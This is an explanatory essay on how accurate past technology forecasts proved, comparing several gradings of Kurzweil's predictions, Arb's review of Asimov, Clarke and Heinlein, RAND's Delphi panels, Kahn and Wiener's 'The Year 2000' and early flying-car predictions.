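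The first group of assessors rated 42% of Kurzweil's 2009 predictions true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. A second group, recruited through a site that awarded points for good deeds, rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at judging himself. According to The New Atlantis, the journalist Alex Knapp reviewed the 2009 predictions for Forbes and also found most of them wrong.

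The evidence from the main group is thin. Luu counted about 500 ratings, only three per statement, and a third of them came from one person who rated every statement.

Armstrong's second assessment, in 2020, was much larger. He divided the book's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements and asked volunteers to judge them against the world of 2019. Of the 46 who signed up, 34 sent in ratings, and 24 of those rated every statement. He received 3,078 ratings in total, or about 29 per statement.

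Just over half of the judgments were "false" and another 15% were "weakly false". About 12% were "true", 12% "weakly true" and 10% "cannot decide". Armstrong had wondered whether ten extra years would help Kurzweil, by letting long trends outweigh short-term noise, or give him more ways to go wrong. The share judged "true" or "weakly true" fell from 42% to 24%, so the extra time seems to have made his predictions less accurate. The comparison is rough because the graders and the statements were both different.

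These percentages are shares of judgments, not of predictions. Luu points out that only 3 of the 105 statements would be rated "true" if each got the average of its ratings, rounded to the nearest grade. He thinks adding up all the votes produces a meaningless number, partly because volunteers could skip statements. For 2019, though, only four volunteers skipped any, and removing them changed none of the percentages at two significant figures.

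Averaging pulls disputed statements towards the middle of the scale. If 80% of graders call a statement true and 20% call it false, its average rounds to "weakly true". Averaging also reduces the number of statements rated "false", which is only 32 of the 105. In the 2019 data, graders seem to have agreed on very few clear successes and about ten times as many clear failures.

### Luu's 7%

In 2022 Luu graded a different set of Kurzweil's predictions, taken from a Wikipedia list. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had linked to the list in an article that repeated the 86% figure. Luu used the list as it stood when Diamandis cited it, and left out bullet points that were too vague or that he couldn't judge. He marked 4 of the remaining 59 as correct, or 7%. Including a few borderline items would make it 7 out of 62, or 11%.

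Kurzweil's 86% covers only predictions for 2009, while more than half of the items on the Wikipedia list are for 2019. Some of the others come from earlier books and have dates as early as 1985. The list also leaves out some correct and incorrect predictions. Kurzweil predicted in his 1990 book that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. He predicted in 1999 that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019, but it was still far lower.

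Luu also counted a prediction as correct only if every part of it was true. One prediction for 2019 was that massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms would be in wide use. He marked it wrong because only neural nets were.

That rule has a large effect on the score. Suppose 42% of single statements are true, as in Armstrong's first assessment, and each bullet point contains three of them. If the statements were independent, all three would be true only 7% of the time. Statements in the same bullet point tend to be true or false together, so the real effect is smaller, but a low score for bundled predictions is still compatible with a much higher score for single ones.

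| Grader | Predictions graded | Items | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 1999 book, for 2009 | 147 | 86%, including "essentially correct" | 2%, with another 12% partly correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 1999 book, for 2009 | 172 | 42%, including "weakly true" | 46% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 1999 book, for 2019 | 105 | 24%, including "weakly true" | 65% |
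| Luu, 2022 | Wikipedia's list, for 1985 to 2019 | 59 | 7% | 93% |

### How the reading changes the grade

One of Kurzweil's clearest successes was about privacy. He wrote that by 2019 people would protect themselves with nearly unbreakable encryption, and that privacy would still be a major political issue because databases would record almost every move a person made. Armstrong's volunteers gave this the second-best average of all 105 statements, and Armstrong thought it was far from obvious in 1999. (The best average went to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue.)

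Yet Luu marked a similar prediction about encryption and privacy wrong because of another claim in the same bullet point of the Wikipedia list. That claim was that cameras would watch all public places and workplaces and keep a permanent record of every action, which was true only of some public spaces in some countries.

Kurzweil's clearest failure was his prediction that full-body virtual reality, fully convincing to the touch, would be widely available by 2019. Every volunteer who rated this prediction called it false, and such technology is still not widely available in 2026.

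That prediction was false on any reading, but how many failures it counts as depends on how a grader divides the text. Armstrong's volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of them false. Three of the five were about this touchable environment, including its use in medical examinations and for sex. A grader who treated the passage as one prediction would have recorded one failure instead of three.

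Dividing a prediction into separate statements can also create easy successes. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, though local roads would remain mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements. One of his volunteers, commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, had marked the first false and the second true, but thought the second was only trivially true.

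The graders disagreed most sharply about wearable computers. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" such as rings and earrings. He marked this correct, citing phones in shirt pockets, music players clipped to sleeves, health monitors woven into underwear and a travel jacket with 18 hidden pockets for gadgets. IEEE Spectrum accepted the part about sizes and shapes but questioned the rest. Luu graded a shorter version, which said people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and marked it wrong because only the book-sized ones existed.

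The graders all knew what was on sale in 2009, but the grade depends on how they read the prediction. It is correct if a phone in a pocket counts as "embedded in clothing", half right if the sentence is graded as two predictions, and wrong if every detail has to hold.

### Was he right but ten years early?

Kurzweil's defenders often say that he gets the future right and the dates slightly wrong, and he makes a version of this argument himself. In 2002 he made a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. If one first passed in 2033, Kapor would win, but Kurzweil thinks his own view of the future would have been more accurate, because his critics expect such things to take centuries or never happen.

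That is a reasonable defence of his general outlook, and several of his predictions did come true late. He expected a supercomputer that could do 2 × 10^16 operations per second in 2009, and the record passed that speed in 2013. His claim that three-dimensional chips were common in 2009 was wrong, but phones and computers now store their data on memory chips with hundreds of stacked layers. He predicted that people who spoke different languages would commonly use translating telephones by 2009. The big phone makers began building live call translation into their products in 2024 and 2025, about 15 years late.

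Some of his predictions for 2019 have also come true since. Programs now make art and music, and some people form close relationships with chatbots. In 2020, a reader looking back at *Assessing Kurzweil* already thought Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but had done much better on software.

Many of Kurzweil's other predictions are far from true in 2026. Computers still run on silicon rather than carbon nanotubes, and data centres still buy spinning hard drives. Most readers still buy books on paper. Robots don't do the housework in most homes, and people can still legally drive on motorways without a computer's help. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but he expected driverless cars mainly on highways, guided by sensors in the road.

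Some predictions came true only temporarily. Kurzweil expected most classes and meetings to be online in 2019. In many countries they moved online in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, but most later moved back.

Life expectancy is the worst case for the "ten years early" defence, because the predicted date keeps moving. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year annually, at which point a person's expected remaining life would stop shrinking. Luu found that life expectancy actually rose by about 0.2 years in the United States in 2001 and 0.3 years worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil was giving 2029 as the date, 18 years later than his 2001 forecast implied.

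Almost any technology forecaster's score improves if the graders wait long enough, since a technology that arrives late usually remains in existence. A fixed ten-year delay also differs from everything taking twice as long as predicted. If Kurzweil is always ten years early, his 2019 predictions should be mostly true in 2029, and his 2045 singularity would come in 2055. If everything takes twice as long, those dates become 2039 and, counting from his 2005 book, 2085. The translating telephone fits the second pattern better, but the supercomputer took only about a third longer than predicted, so no single correction fixes all his dates. Kurzweil has not applied one, and in 2024 he still expected human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

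Kurzweil says he began forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, and he wanted his own products to suit the world they would be sold in. Predicting a technology too early works against that purpose. IEEE Spectrum points out that a business that relied on speech translation being widespread by 2009 would have been in trouble.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Kurzweil is only one forecaster, and he is famous for bold predictions. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted a less selective test. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that nobody can see that far ahead. He paid Arb Research, a small research firm, to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century.

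Karnofsky picked Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein because he remembered hearing the phrase "Big Three". They were famous for their stories rather than their accuracy, and Arb ignored the stories. It collected 475 books, essays and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction, and searched them by software and by hand for predictions. It found hundreds, most for at least 30 years ahead. Paid workers helped grade each prediction as unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from one (already generally known) to five (no existing trend pointed to it).

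After setting aside the ambiguous cases, Karnofsky judged about half of Asimov's and Clarke's predictions correct, and about 35% of Heinlein's. Asimov impressed him most because his predictions were specific and hard to get right. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and photographs and read from books. Many of Clarke's predictions were about details of rocketry and were difficult to grade.

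Karnofsky thought Heinlein's record was really bad, since many of his correct predictions were obvious, such as that nobody would have invented time travel. Heinlein also predicted both that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that medicine would have conquered it, so one of the two predictions had to be right.

The choice of these three writers may still bias the results a little in their favor. Science fiction readers decide over decades which authors become classics, and they may prefer those whose ideas of the future have aged well. If so, the three writers' non-fiction would look better than that of a typical thoughtful writer of the time.

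Arb offered to pay anyone who found a mistake in its data, and readers soon challenged some grades. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel was much less than fifty years away. Arb marked this wrong, and a reader objected that Sputnik had gone up eight years later. Arb replied that Heinlein clearly meant travel for ordinary people, because the passage describes a frail, elderly aunt who lives on the Moon and wants her relatives to visit.

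The same reader found an error in the other direction. Heinlein had predicted that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb had marked this right, apparently because aircraft have autopilots. Arb agreed to change the grade to ambiguous, though the reader thought the prediction was wrong.

Luu objects to several other items that Arb graded as successes because he doesn't think they are predictions. One is a statement that people "may well" make full use of the computer's ability to foster creativity, which would be true whatever happened. Another is a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting.

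### Is the record "fine"?

Karnofsky judged these futurists' record "fine". He considered them mediocre as a group but not hopeless, about what he would expect from thoughtful people making casual guesses. He rated Kurzweil somewhere between mediocre and fine, based on the 2009 and 2019 assessments. He thought people should take forecasters of advanced AI more seriously than Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, because those forecasters survey experts, write long reports and state probabilities.

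Luu thinks Karnofsky rounded up at each step. Karnofsky left near misses out of his hit rates, but Luu counts them as misses. For Kurzweil, Karnofsky compared "true" and "weakly true" predictions with "false" and "weakly false" ones, whereas Luu accepts only "true". Arb itself warned that most of the predictions were very vague and that almost none named a measurable result and a year. Luu therefore thinks a 50% score on them is little evidence of how precise forecasts will do.

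Luu also doubts that more effort improves a forecast whose main input is a guess. His example is the biological-anchors forecast, in which the probability of transformative AI ranges from 34% if computers stop getting cheaper to 88% if computation becomes free. The forecast had only a rough estimate of how much cheaper computation would get. Luu was right that the result depended on an uncertain growth rate, but the input that proved badly wrong was algorithmic progress, and that error made the predicted dates too late.

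Luu and Karnofsky agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would score well above the futurists he graded himself, even under stricter rules, and Karnofsky accepts that Kurzweil was too aggressive. They disagree about whether a record like this gives any reason to trust a forecast about AI. Karnofsky only needs to show that long-range forecasts are worth considering, and a hit rate of a third to a half on difficult questions is enough for that, though not for relying on a particular year.

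### What separated better forecasters from worse

Luu graded Kurzweil and several others. He took his subjects from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them for their results. All of them did badly, so he added some people he remembered as having good records.

| Forecaster | Predictions graded | Luu's score |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | First part of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
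| Ray Kurzweil | Wikipedia's list | 7% |
| Patrick Dixon, business futurist | *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | Nine predictions from 2004 | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 23 public bets | 100% |

Some of the most famous futurists are missing because their predictions were too vague to score. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) makes few definite predictions, and Luu thinks the trends it picked were often about to end.

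According to Luu, the better forecasters knew their subject well and studied their own mistakes. Yegge had worked at Amazon and later joined Google, where he could see what was changing in the software industry. When he later reviewed his old predictions, he graded himself more harshly than Luu had. Luu was also impressed by internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, in which Bill Gates and his colleagues foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other programs, as Windows was. Luu couldn't score these memos because they gave no dates.

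The weaker forecasters applied one or two big ideas to everything, and Luu thinks they understood most of their topics only superficially. Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have many of them by 2005. He was roughly right about the price, but he also expected mobile phones to spread very quickly, which would leave little reason to install more lines. Kaku interviewed over 150 scientists for his book and still predicted that the microprocessor would be obsolete by 2020. He expected chipmakers to reach the limits of printing with ultraviolet light and switch to something like optical or DNA computers.

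The forecasters' knowledge helps explain these results, but the survey can't show how much. Luu chose the good forecasters because he already thought they were good, and nine predictions is a very small sample. Yegge also mostly predicted moderate changes in his own industry five to ten years ahead, while Kurzweil predicted a transformed world up to 20 years ahead. Luu replies that boldness doesn't excuse Kurzweil, because his few correct predictions were dull, such as the wider use of cochlear implants for deaf people and the absence of a worldwide economic collapse.

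Caplan got his perfect score by waiting for someone to make an unlikely claim and betting against it, so he is nearly always on the safe side. He was also lucky once, when he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020 and Britain left on 31 January 2020. Luu points out that this method will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. Caplan's score therefore reflects good judgement about other people's claims, but doesn't show that he can predict when a new technology will arrive.

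### Data or standards?

Graders disagree about Kurzweil mostly because they apply different standards. Before recruiting volunteers, Armstrong graded ten of the 2009 predictions himself, picked at random. He found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. A reader who graded the same ten, using much the same facts, gave Kurzweil 10% to 20%. The reader thought his score was lower mainly because he required every part of a prediction to be right, while Armstrong gave credit when most of it was.

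The choice of predictions explains some of the remaining gap, since Luu included many more for 2019. Disagreements about facts explain less of it, though they sometimes matter. For example, Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that many if not most new semiconductors were three-dimensional, but IEEE Spectrum cited a 2008 market survey projecting that even in 2015 such devices would make up only about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest.

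A test of how far to trust predicted dates should count late arrivals as misses. It also makes sense to grade the parts of a compound prediction separately, so that one bad detail doesn't hide a good forecast. Armstrong's assessments come closest to this approach. They suggest that about 40% of Kurzweil's statements were at least roughly right after ten years and about 25% after twenty. These figures combine easy and difficult statements.

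None of these grades shows whether Kurzweil did better than other informed people would have, because nobody asked them to judge the same predictions in 1999. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* recalled reading the book at school when it came out and marking in the margins which predictions he agreed with. Similar notes from a few hundred readers would have made a good baseline.

### Grading with language models

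Arb's project took about eight weeks of work, so it would be slow to repeat for other writers. Around 2025, Jonny Spicer, who worked at the forecasting organisation Sage, tried to automate part of the work with language models in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*. Spicer gave the models an article that Asimov had written for the Toronto Star and asked them to list its predictions about technology and grade them on Arb's scale.

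OpenAI's GPT-4o was too inconsistent to use. It found from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, found between 12 and 17. In a run that Spicer considered typical, it found 15 predictions, which matched 10 of Arb's 14. Some of Arb's were broader, so several of the model's predictions could match a single one. It missed two predictions about birth rates, probably because they didn't seem to be about technology. It also missed two about space, which it may have merged with others.

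The model gave the same grade as Arb to seven of the ten matched predictions, about twice as many as random guessing would achieve, but ten predictions from one article are too few to show how reliable it is. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions several times to bring the model's grades, which were generally harsher, closer to Arb's. He expected more examples to raise the agreement to about 90%. Such agreement would show that a model can copy Arb's standards, including any that Luu rejects.

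Spicer automated only the search for predictions and the grading. Collecting the texts had taken Arb five of its eight weeks, and he expected that step to remain slow. He also didn't know whether the method would work on writers who only imply their predictions, as many futurists do. The method's main advantage may be that a model can grade the same predictions by both strict and generous rules, to measure how much of a forecaster's score depends on the grader.

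## Two professional forecasts of the 1960s

Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were also among the 82 experts whom Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer questioned for the RAND Corporation in 1963 and 1964, in one of the first systematic attempts to predict new technologies. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation that Kahn had co-founded, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Both teams wanted to help governments plan, and most of the dates they predicted have now passed.

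### How RAND's panels arrived at a date

Experts who discuss a question face to face often defer to the most forceful person in the room. The Delphi method is meant to prevent this by keeping answers anonymous, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). Gordon and Helmer set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who replied at least once, 35 worked at RAND and seven more were RAND consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires, and on average 14 or 15 people answered each one, so a typical median date reflects only about that many people's views.

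The science panel's dates took four rounds:

1. The experts named inventions that the world urgently needed and could have within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer combined the suggestions into 49 items.
2. For each item, every expert divided 100% of probability among a series of periods. Gordon and Helmer worked out the year in which that expert's running total reached 50%, then took the median of those years across the panel.
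3. The experts agreed reasonably well on ten items, so Gordon and Helmer announced those results and invited objections. They picked 17 of the other 39 for further study and asked anyone far from the majority to explain why.
4. The experts saw the majority's view and the minority's reasons, and could change their dates.

By the end, the range covering the middle half of the answers had typically narrowed to five-eighths of its original width. Good arguments may explain some of this narrowing, but people also move towards a majority when they can see one. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons. They had also dropped some less important items on which the answers differed widely, so the published results probably overstate how much the panels agreed.

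Even then, the experts disagreed a lot about distant events. On average, the middle half of their answers spanned about as many years as there were between 1964 and the median date. For an event with a median of 2000, the middle half ran from about 1988 to 2024. Gordon and Helmer also asked for the year by which an event was 90% likely, and this was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year by which it was 50% likely. An event judged 50% likely by 1986 would therefore typically be judged 90% likely by about 2004.

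### Eight of RAND's dates

| Event | Even chance by | Middle half of answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global system of communication satellites | 1968 | 1967–1970 | 1969, when Intelsat's satellites covered all three major oceans |
| Effective birth control by a pill or other simple, cheap means | 1970 | 1970–1983 | Already on sale in the United States in 1960 |
| New synthetic materials for ultra-light construction | 1971 | 1970–1978 | Too vague. Laboratories already had carbon fibre in 1964, and Kevlar went on sale in the early 1970s |
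| Widespread, accepted use of drugs to change personality | 1983 | 1980–2000 | Too vague. Millions took Valium in the 1970s, but mainly to treat anxiety |
| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | Not yet. No fusion plant supplies electricity |
| Substantial control of regional weather at acceptable cost | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not yet. Cloud seeding has small and disputed effects |
| A machine that understands IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | 1984–2000 | The 2020s at the earliest. Chatbots do well on such tests, but may have seen the questions in training |
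| Correcting some hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | 2000, when French doctors reported restoring the immune systems of infants with an inherited disease |

The gene therapy forecast is the most impressive, since it was made 36 years ahead and was right to the year. But it covered only the treatment's feasibility, and regulators took many more years to approve such treatments for general use. The birth control forecast predicted almost nothing new, unless the panel meant a method cheap enough for poor countries.

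Fusion power, weather control and the IQ machine missed both their even-chance dates and the later dates by which the panels' usual ratio implies they were 90% likely. Those later dates were 2004 for fusion and about 2011 for the other two. These eight examples can't show how often the panels were this wrong, because they are too few and were chosen for variety.

Gordon and Helmer thought that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and the IQ item shows how hard it was to fix them. The automation panel first considered when computers would become "the most significant intelligence on earth", and the answers ranged so widely that the upper quartile was "never". Gordon and Helmer then asked instead when a machine would understand IQ tests and score above 150, and the range narrowed to 1984–2000. The new question is much easier to check, but a machine could score above 150 without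 being the most significant intelligence on earth, so the panel reached agreement partly by answering a different question.

### Even chances that turned into certainties

Gordon and Helmer warned readers not to rely too heavily on the dates, but they also combined them into descriptions of the world in 1984 and 2000. Their description of 1984 included a permanent lunar base, widely accepted personality drugs and machines that translated languages. They wrote mostly in the plain future tense, although each development had only an even chance of happening by its date, and the whole description was far less likely to come true than any single part of it.

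Helmer (1967), in *Prospects of Technological Progress*, sorted his forecasts for 2000 by confidence. He called it "virtually certain" that the world would have more than five billion people and that central data banks would give automated access to information. Both came true, but he was just as confident that personality drugs would become as common as alcohol.

Helmer's second group, which he considered "very probable", had six items: economical fusion power, regional weather control, large-scale ocean mining, artificial life in a test tube, immunisation against all bacterial and viral diseases, and machines that worked with scientists as intelligent collaborators. None had clearly arrived by 2000. Artificial life has the strongest claim, because chemists made a simple self-replicating molecule in 1986. RAND's panel had said that self-replicating molecules would count, but Helmer left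 out that detail. Control of hereditary defects, which doctors had begun to achieve in 2000, was in his third, less probable group.

### The hundred innovations in *The Year 2000*

Kahn had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND before he turned to long-range forecasting. In 1965 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up a commission on the year 2000 and asked him to compile likely developments for it to study. He and Wiener drew on five years of work by the Hudson Institute for the book.

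They had a fairly loose rule for choosing the 100 innovations. An innovation qualified if they could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000, usually long before. They themselves "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". They also listed 25 less likely innovations, which they described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", and ten radical possibilities that they didn't expect by 2000.

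Kahn and Wiener stated how likely they thought the items on their list of innovations were, so it seems fair to grade the list. They denied that they were trying to predict "any particular aspect" of the future, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, written for Open Philanthropy, takes this disclaimer to cover the book's broad scenarios. Kahn and Wiener pointed out that even the most probable scenario might have less than a 1% chance.

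Muehlhauser used the shorter list of 25 innovations to work out the implied probabilities. Odds of five to one against and five to one on correspond to chances of 17% and 83%. If the 25 were less likely than the main 100, each of the 100 must have had a chance above 83%. This supports the simplest reading of the authors' remark, that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations by 2000.

### What Albright's judges found

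Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people grade the list. They had backgrounds in a range of sciences, some in industry and some in universities. Each judge rated every forecast separately on a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo", a remarkable prediction that had come true
2. "Okay", a good prediction that had come true
3. "Not yet", something that might still happen
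4. "Oops", simply wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% passed.

The four best-rated forecasts were:

- cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, both locally and worldwide
- pervasive business use of computers
- broadcasts from satellites directly to home receivers
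- many uses for lasers and masers (the microwave equivalent of lasers), from measuring to welding

The four worst forecasts were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap, reasonably effective defences against ballistic missiles.

If Kahn and Wiener expected 90% or more of the list to come true, they were badly overconfident. Muehlhauser compares them with untrained people, who tend to be right 70% to 80% of the time on fairly difficult general-knowledge questions when they claim to be 90% sure. He also considers a more charitable reading, in which Kahn and Wiener agreed with 90% to 95% of the estimates but took "very likely" to mean a chance of 65% to 90%. On that reading, they should still have expected at least 58 of the innovations to happen.

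Kahn and Wiener set one deadline for their whole list, so an innovation that arrived in 1999 counts the same as one that arrived in 1970. Even a perfect score would not have shown that they could predict the right year for each. RAND's panels attempted something harder by giving each event its own date.

### Why computing did better

In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. The judges rated about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication correct, but less than about half in each of the other fields, which include transport and infrastructure, health, materials and defence.

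Albright's explanation is that computing and communication already had strong trends in 1967. Equipment was becoming more capable and cheaper, and he thinks each improvement helped cause the next. When experiments cost less, more people can try things and learn from them, and their inventions reduce costs again. Kahn and Wiener could therefore extend an existing trend.

People could see the trend at the time. In the same year, Helmer wrote that over about twenty years the cost of electronic components had fallen by a factor of 100,000 and their speed had risen by the same factor. At that rate, cost halved and speed doubled about every 14 months.

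But many trends in other fields stopped. The economist John Kay argues that anyone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport and medicine would have expected far more progress than happened. He thinks the Hudson Institute did this. The cruising speed of airliners, for example, roughly tripled between the mid-1930s and the late 1950s. Concorde then more than doubled it, but airlines retired Concorde in 2003, and today's airliners are about as fast as those of 1960.

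Nuclear power also looked like a reliable trend. Kahn and Wiener suspected that countries would start building fast-breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use, in the mid-1970s and build them widely in the 1980s and 1990s. France, Britain and the Soviet Union started up breeders in the 1970s, but few other countries followed because uranium stayed cheap and breeders cost more than ordinary reactors.

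Some trends outside computing did last. Cereal yields per hectare roughly doubled between the early 1960s and 2000. Helmer correctly predicted that the world would grow much more food, but he expected farmers to rely mainly on desalinated seawater. Most of the gain came from fertiliser, irrigation and better crop varieties.

World population is another example, and RAND's experts did worse on it than a simple extrapolation would have. At the 2% annual growth of the time, the 1963 population of about 3.1 billion would have reached 6.5 billion in 2000. The population panel expected growth to slow and forecast 5.1 billion, but the true figure was about 6.1 billion. Growth did slow, but much later than the panel expected. Bauman points out in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a review for RAND, that the panel's forecast of eight billion people by 2100 was about 80 years late.

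Albright's explanation therefore needs an extra condition, because a visible trend helps a forecaster only if it lasts. In 1967 nobody could be sure which trends would last for 33 years. The National Research Council similarly notes that extrapolation can fail when the forces behind a trend change. A forecaster who relies on a trend should be able to explain what drives it and how much further it can go.

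The computing trend also helped with only some kinds of forecast. RAND's automation panel gave several computing developments an even chance of happening by dates between 1974 and 1979, including automated searches of legal information and direct links between shops and banks to check credit. Lawyers could use the Lexis search service from 1973, and American card networks began approving purchases electronically that year. Both developments mainly needed cheaper storage, processing and communication.

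The panel forecast grammatically correct automatic translation for the same period, but translation services reached a decent standard only around 2016, when they switched to neural networks. Programmers in the 1970s lacked the methods as well as the hardware. The panel also expected office automation to displace a quarter of the workforce by the late 1970s. Computers had spread through offices by then, but American employment rose from about 69 million in 1964 to 99 million in 1980.

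The 80% score should therefore increase our trust in forecasts of computing cost or speed more than our trust in forecasts of what computers will be able to do. Kahn and Wiener's highly rated forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" could come true without the machines being intelligent.

### What hindsight may have done to the ratings

Albright's judges knew how the century had turned out, and that knowledge could greatly affect their ratings because his scale combines whether a prediction came true with how remarkable it was. If seven judges rate a forecast "okay" and the eighth rates it "not yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. If one of the seven rates it "bingo" instead, the average is exactly 2 and it passes. Judges around 2000 had just watched the internet spread, so they may have been readier to call a computing forecast remarkable than an equally correct one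 about materials.

Knowing the outcome also makes vague wording look better. Kahn and Wiener suggested that the cheap communication system might use "satellites, lasers, and light pipes". Readers today will easily recognise the internet and optical fibre in this description. The laser forecast listed eight kinds of use, including power transmission, which was not in practical use by 2000. Luu, who gave Kurzweil credit only when every part of a prediction was true, would presumably have marked the forecast wrong, but it was among the judges' four favourites.

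Hindsight may have lowered the rating of the forecast about nuclear explosives. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 nuclear explosions for civilian purposes between 1965 and 1988, including some to dig reservoirs and stimulate oil and gas wells. Governments gave up the technique, largely because of the radioactivity. A judge who remembers it as an abandoned idea will probably rate the forecast lower than one who asks only whether anyone used the technique. Kay makes the same distinction about automated department stores, which he says are technically feasible but unwanted.

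Luck could also explain part of computing's lead. If the nine fields were about the same size, each had around 11 forecasts, and computing's 80% means about nine were correct. Even if every forecast had the same 45% chance of being correct, at least one field would get nine or more correct about one time in eight. Luck is a less likely explanation if computing had more than an equal share of the forecasts. Albright also had a good reason to expect computing to do well, so the lead is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

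Muehlhauser thinks it is hard to say how good the 45% is, partly because nobody collected a baseline in 1967. He also finds it slightly hard to believe that Kahn and Wiener expected nearly everything on such a radical list to happen, but concludes that they probably did. The judges disagreed considerably about how many forecasts had come true, especially vague ones such as new techniques for keeping fit.

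RAND's earlier survey allows a rough comparison with Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on a few items. Its science panel expected a long coma that would allow "a form of time travel" in 2600 or later, if ever. Kahn and Wiener listed human hibernation for months or years as very likely by 2000. The two ideas aren't identical, but informed people at the time would probably have been more sceptical of hibernation than Kahn and Wiener were. RAND's experts made much the same mistake about missile defence as Kahn and Wiener, expecting ground-launched missiles to be quite effective against intercontinental missiles by 1984.

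## Flying cars

People have predicted flying cars for about a hundred years, and inventors have flown working ones since 1937. The forecasters were right that flying cars could be built, but hardly anyone bought one, and people still disagree about whether the reason is physics, cost or regulation.

### Ford and the magazines

Popular Science's *Looking back at Henry Ford's Flivver* (2001) reprints part of a November 1926 story in which experts expected everyone to be flying their own machines soon. The story featured Henry Ford's "sky flivver", a one-seat, 350-pound plane with a top speed of about 100 miles an hour. The experts thought the timing depended on how quickly foolproof aircraft won the public's confidence. Demand would then allow mass production, and prices would fall as they had for cars. Ford's company flew at least three versions, but Ford lost interest after one crashed in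 1928 and killed its pilot, Harry Brooks.

Later that year a Detroit manufacturer, probably Ford, said in the Poverty Bay Herald's *Planes of the Future* (1928) that aeroplanes might be as common in ten years as cars had been ten years earlier. Americans owned more than five million cars in 1918 but only about 10,000 civil aircraft in 1938, so he was wrong by a factor of about 500. In the same interview he predicted, more accurately, that aviation would move away from small flivvers towards large planes.

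Ford's best-known prediction is "Mark my word: A combination airplane and motor car is coming". The Henry Ford museum's *Henry Ford Quotations* (2025) traces it to Forbes magazine of 1 March 1940. In 1941 he told the Detroit Times that he could picture a time when "almost every family will have a small plane in their back yard". He gave no year for either prediction. The first had already come true in 1937, when Waldo Waterman flew a car with detachable wings in California. The second, which was about wide use, has still not come true.

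After the Second World War, several manufacturers expected a boom in private flying. The aircraft maker Convair built a small car that could carry a wing, tail and aircraft engine on its roof, and Popular Mechanics featured an early version in 1946. The next model crashed in November 1947 when it ran out of fuel, reportedly because the pilot had checked the car's fuel gauge instead of the aircraft's. Convair flew a second one, then dropped the project. Magazines kept predicting flying cars. According to the World Economic Forum's *10 predictions for the future that got it wildly wrong*, a 1966 Reader's Digest article predicted them by 1999.

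### The Aerocar

Moulton Taylor, a former navy pilot, came closest to selling flying cars in quantity. His Aerocar first flew in December 1949. It had two seats and cruised at about 100 miles an hour in the air. On the road it could do about 60, towing its folded wings. One person could convert it in five minutes.

American regulators took until 1956 to certify the Aerocar. They found hundreds of details that needed attention, mostly involving the strength of the folding wings, according to The Museum of Flight's *Lilian Verneil (Gregory) Taylor Aerocar Collection*. Taylor's team expected the market to become as big as the car market. They planned to build two a day and sell them for $3,000 to $4,000, less than twice the price of an ordinary new car.

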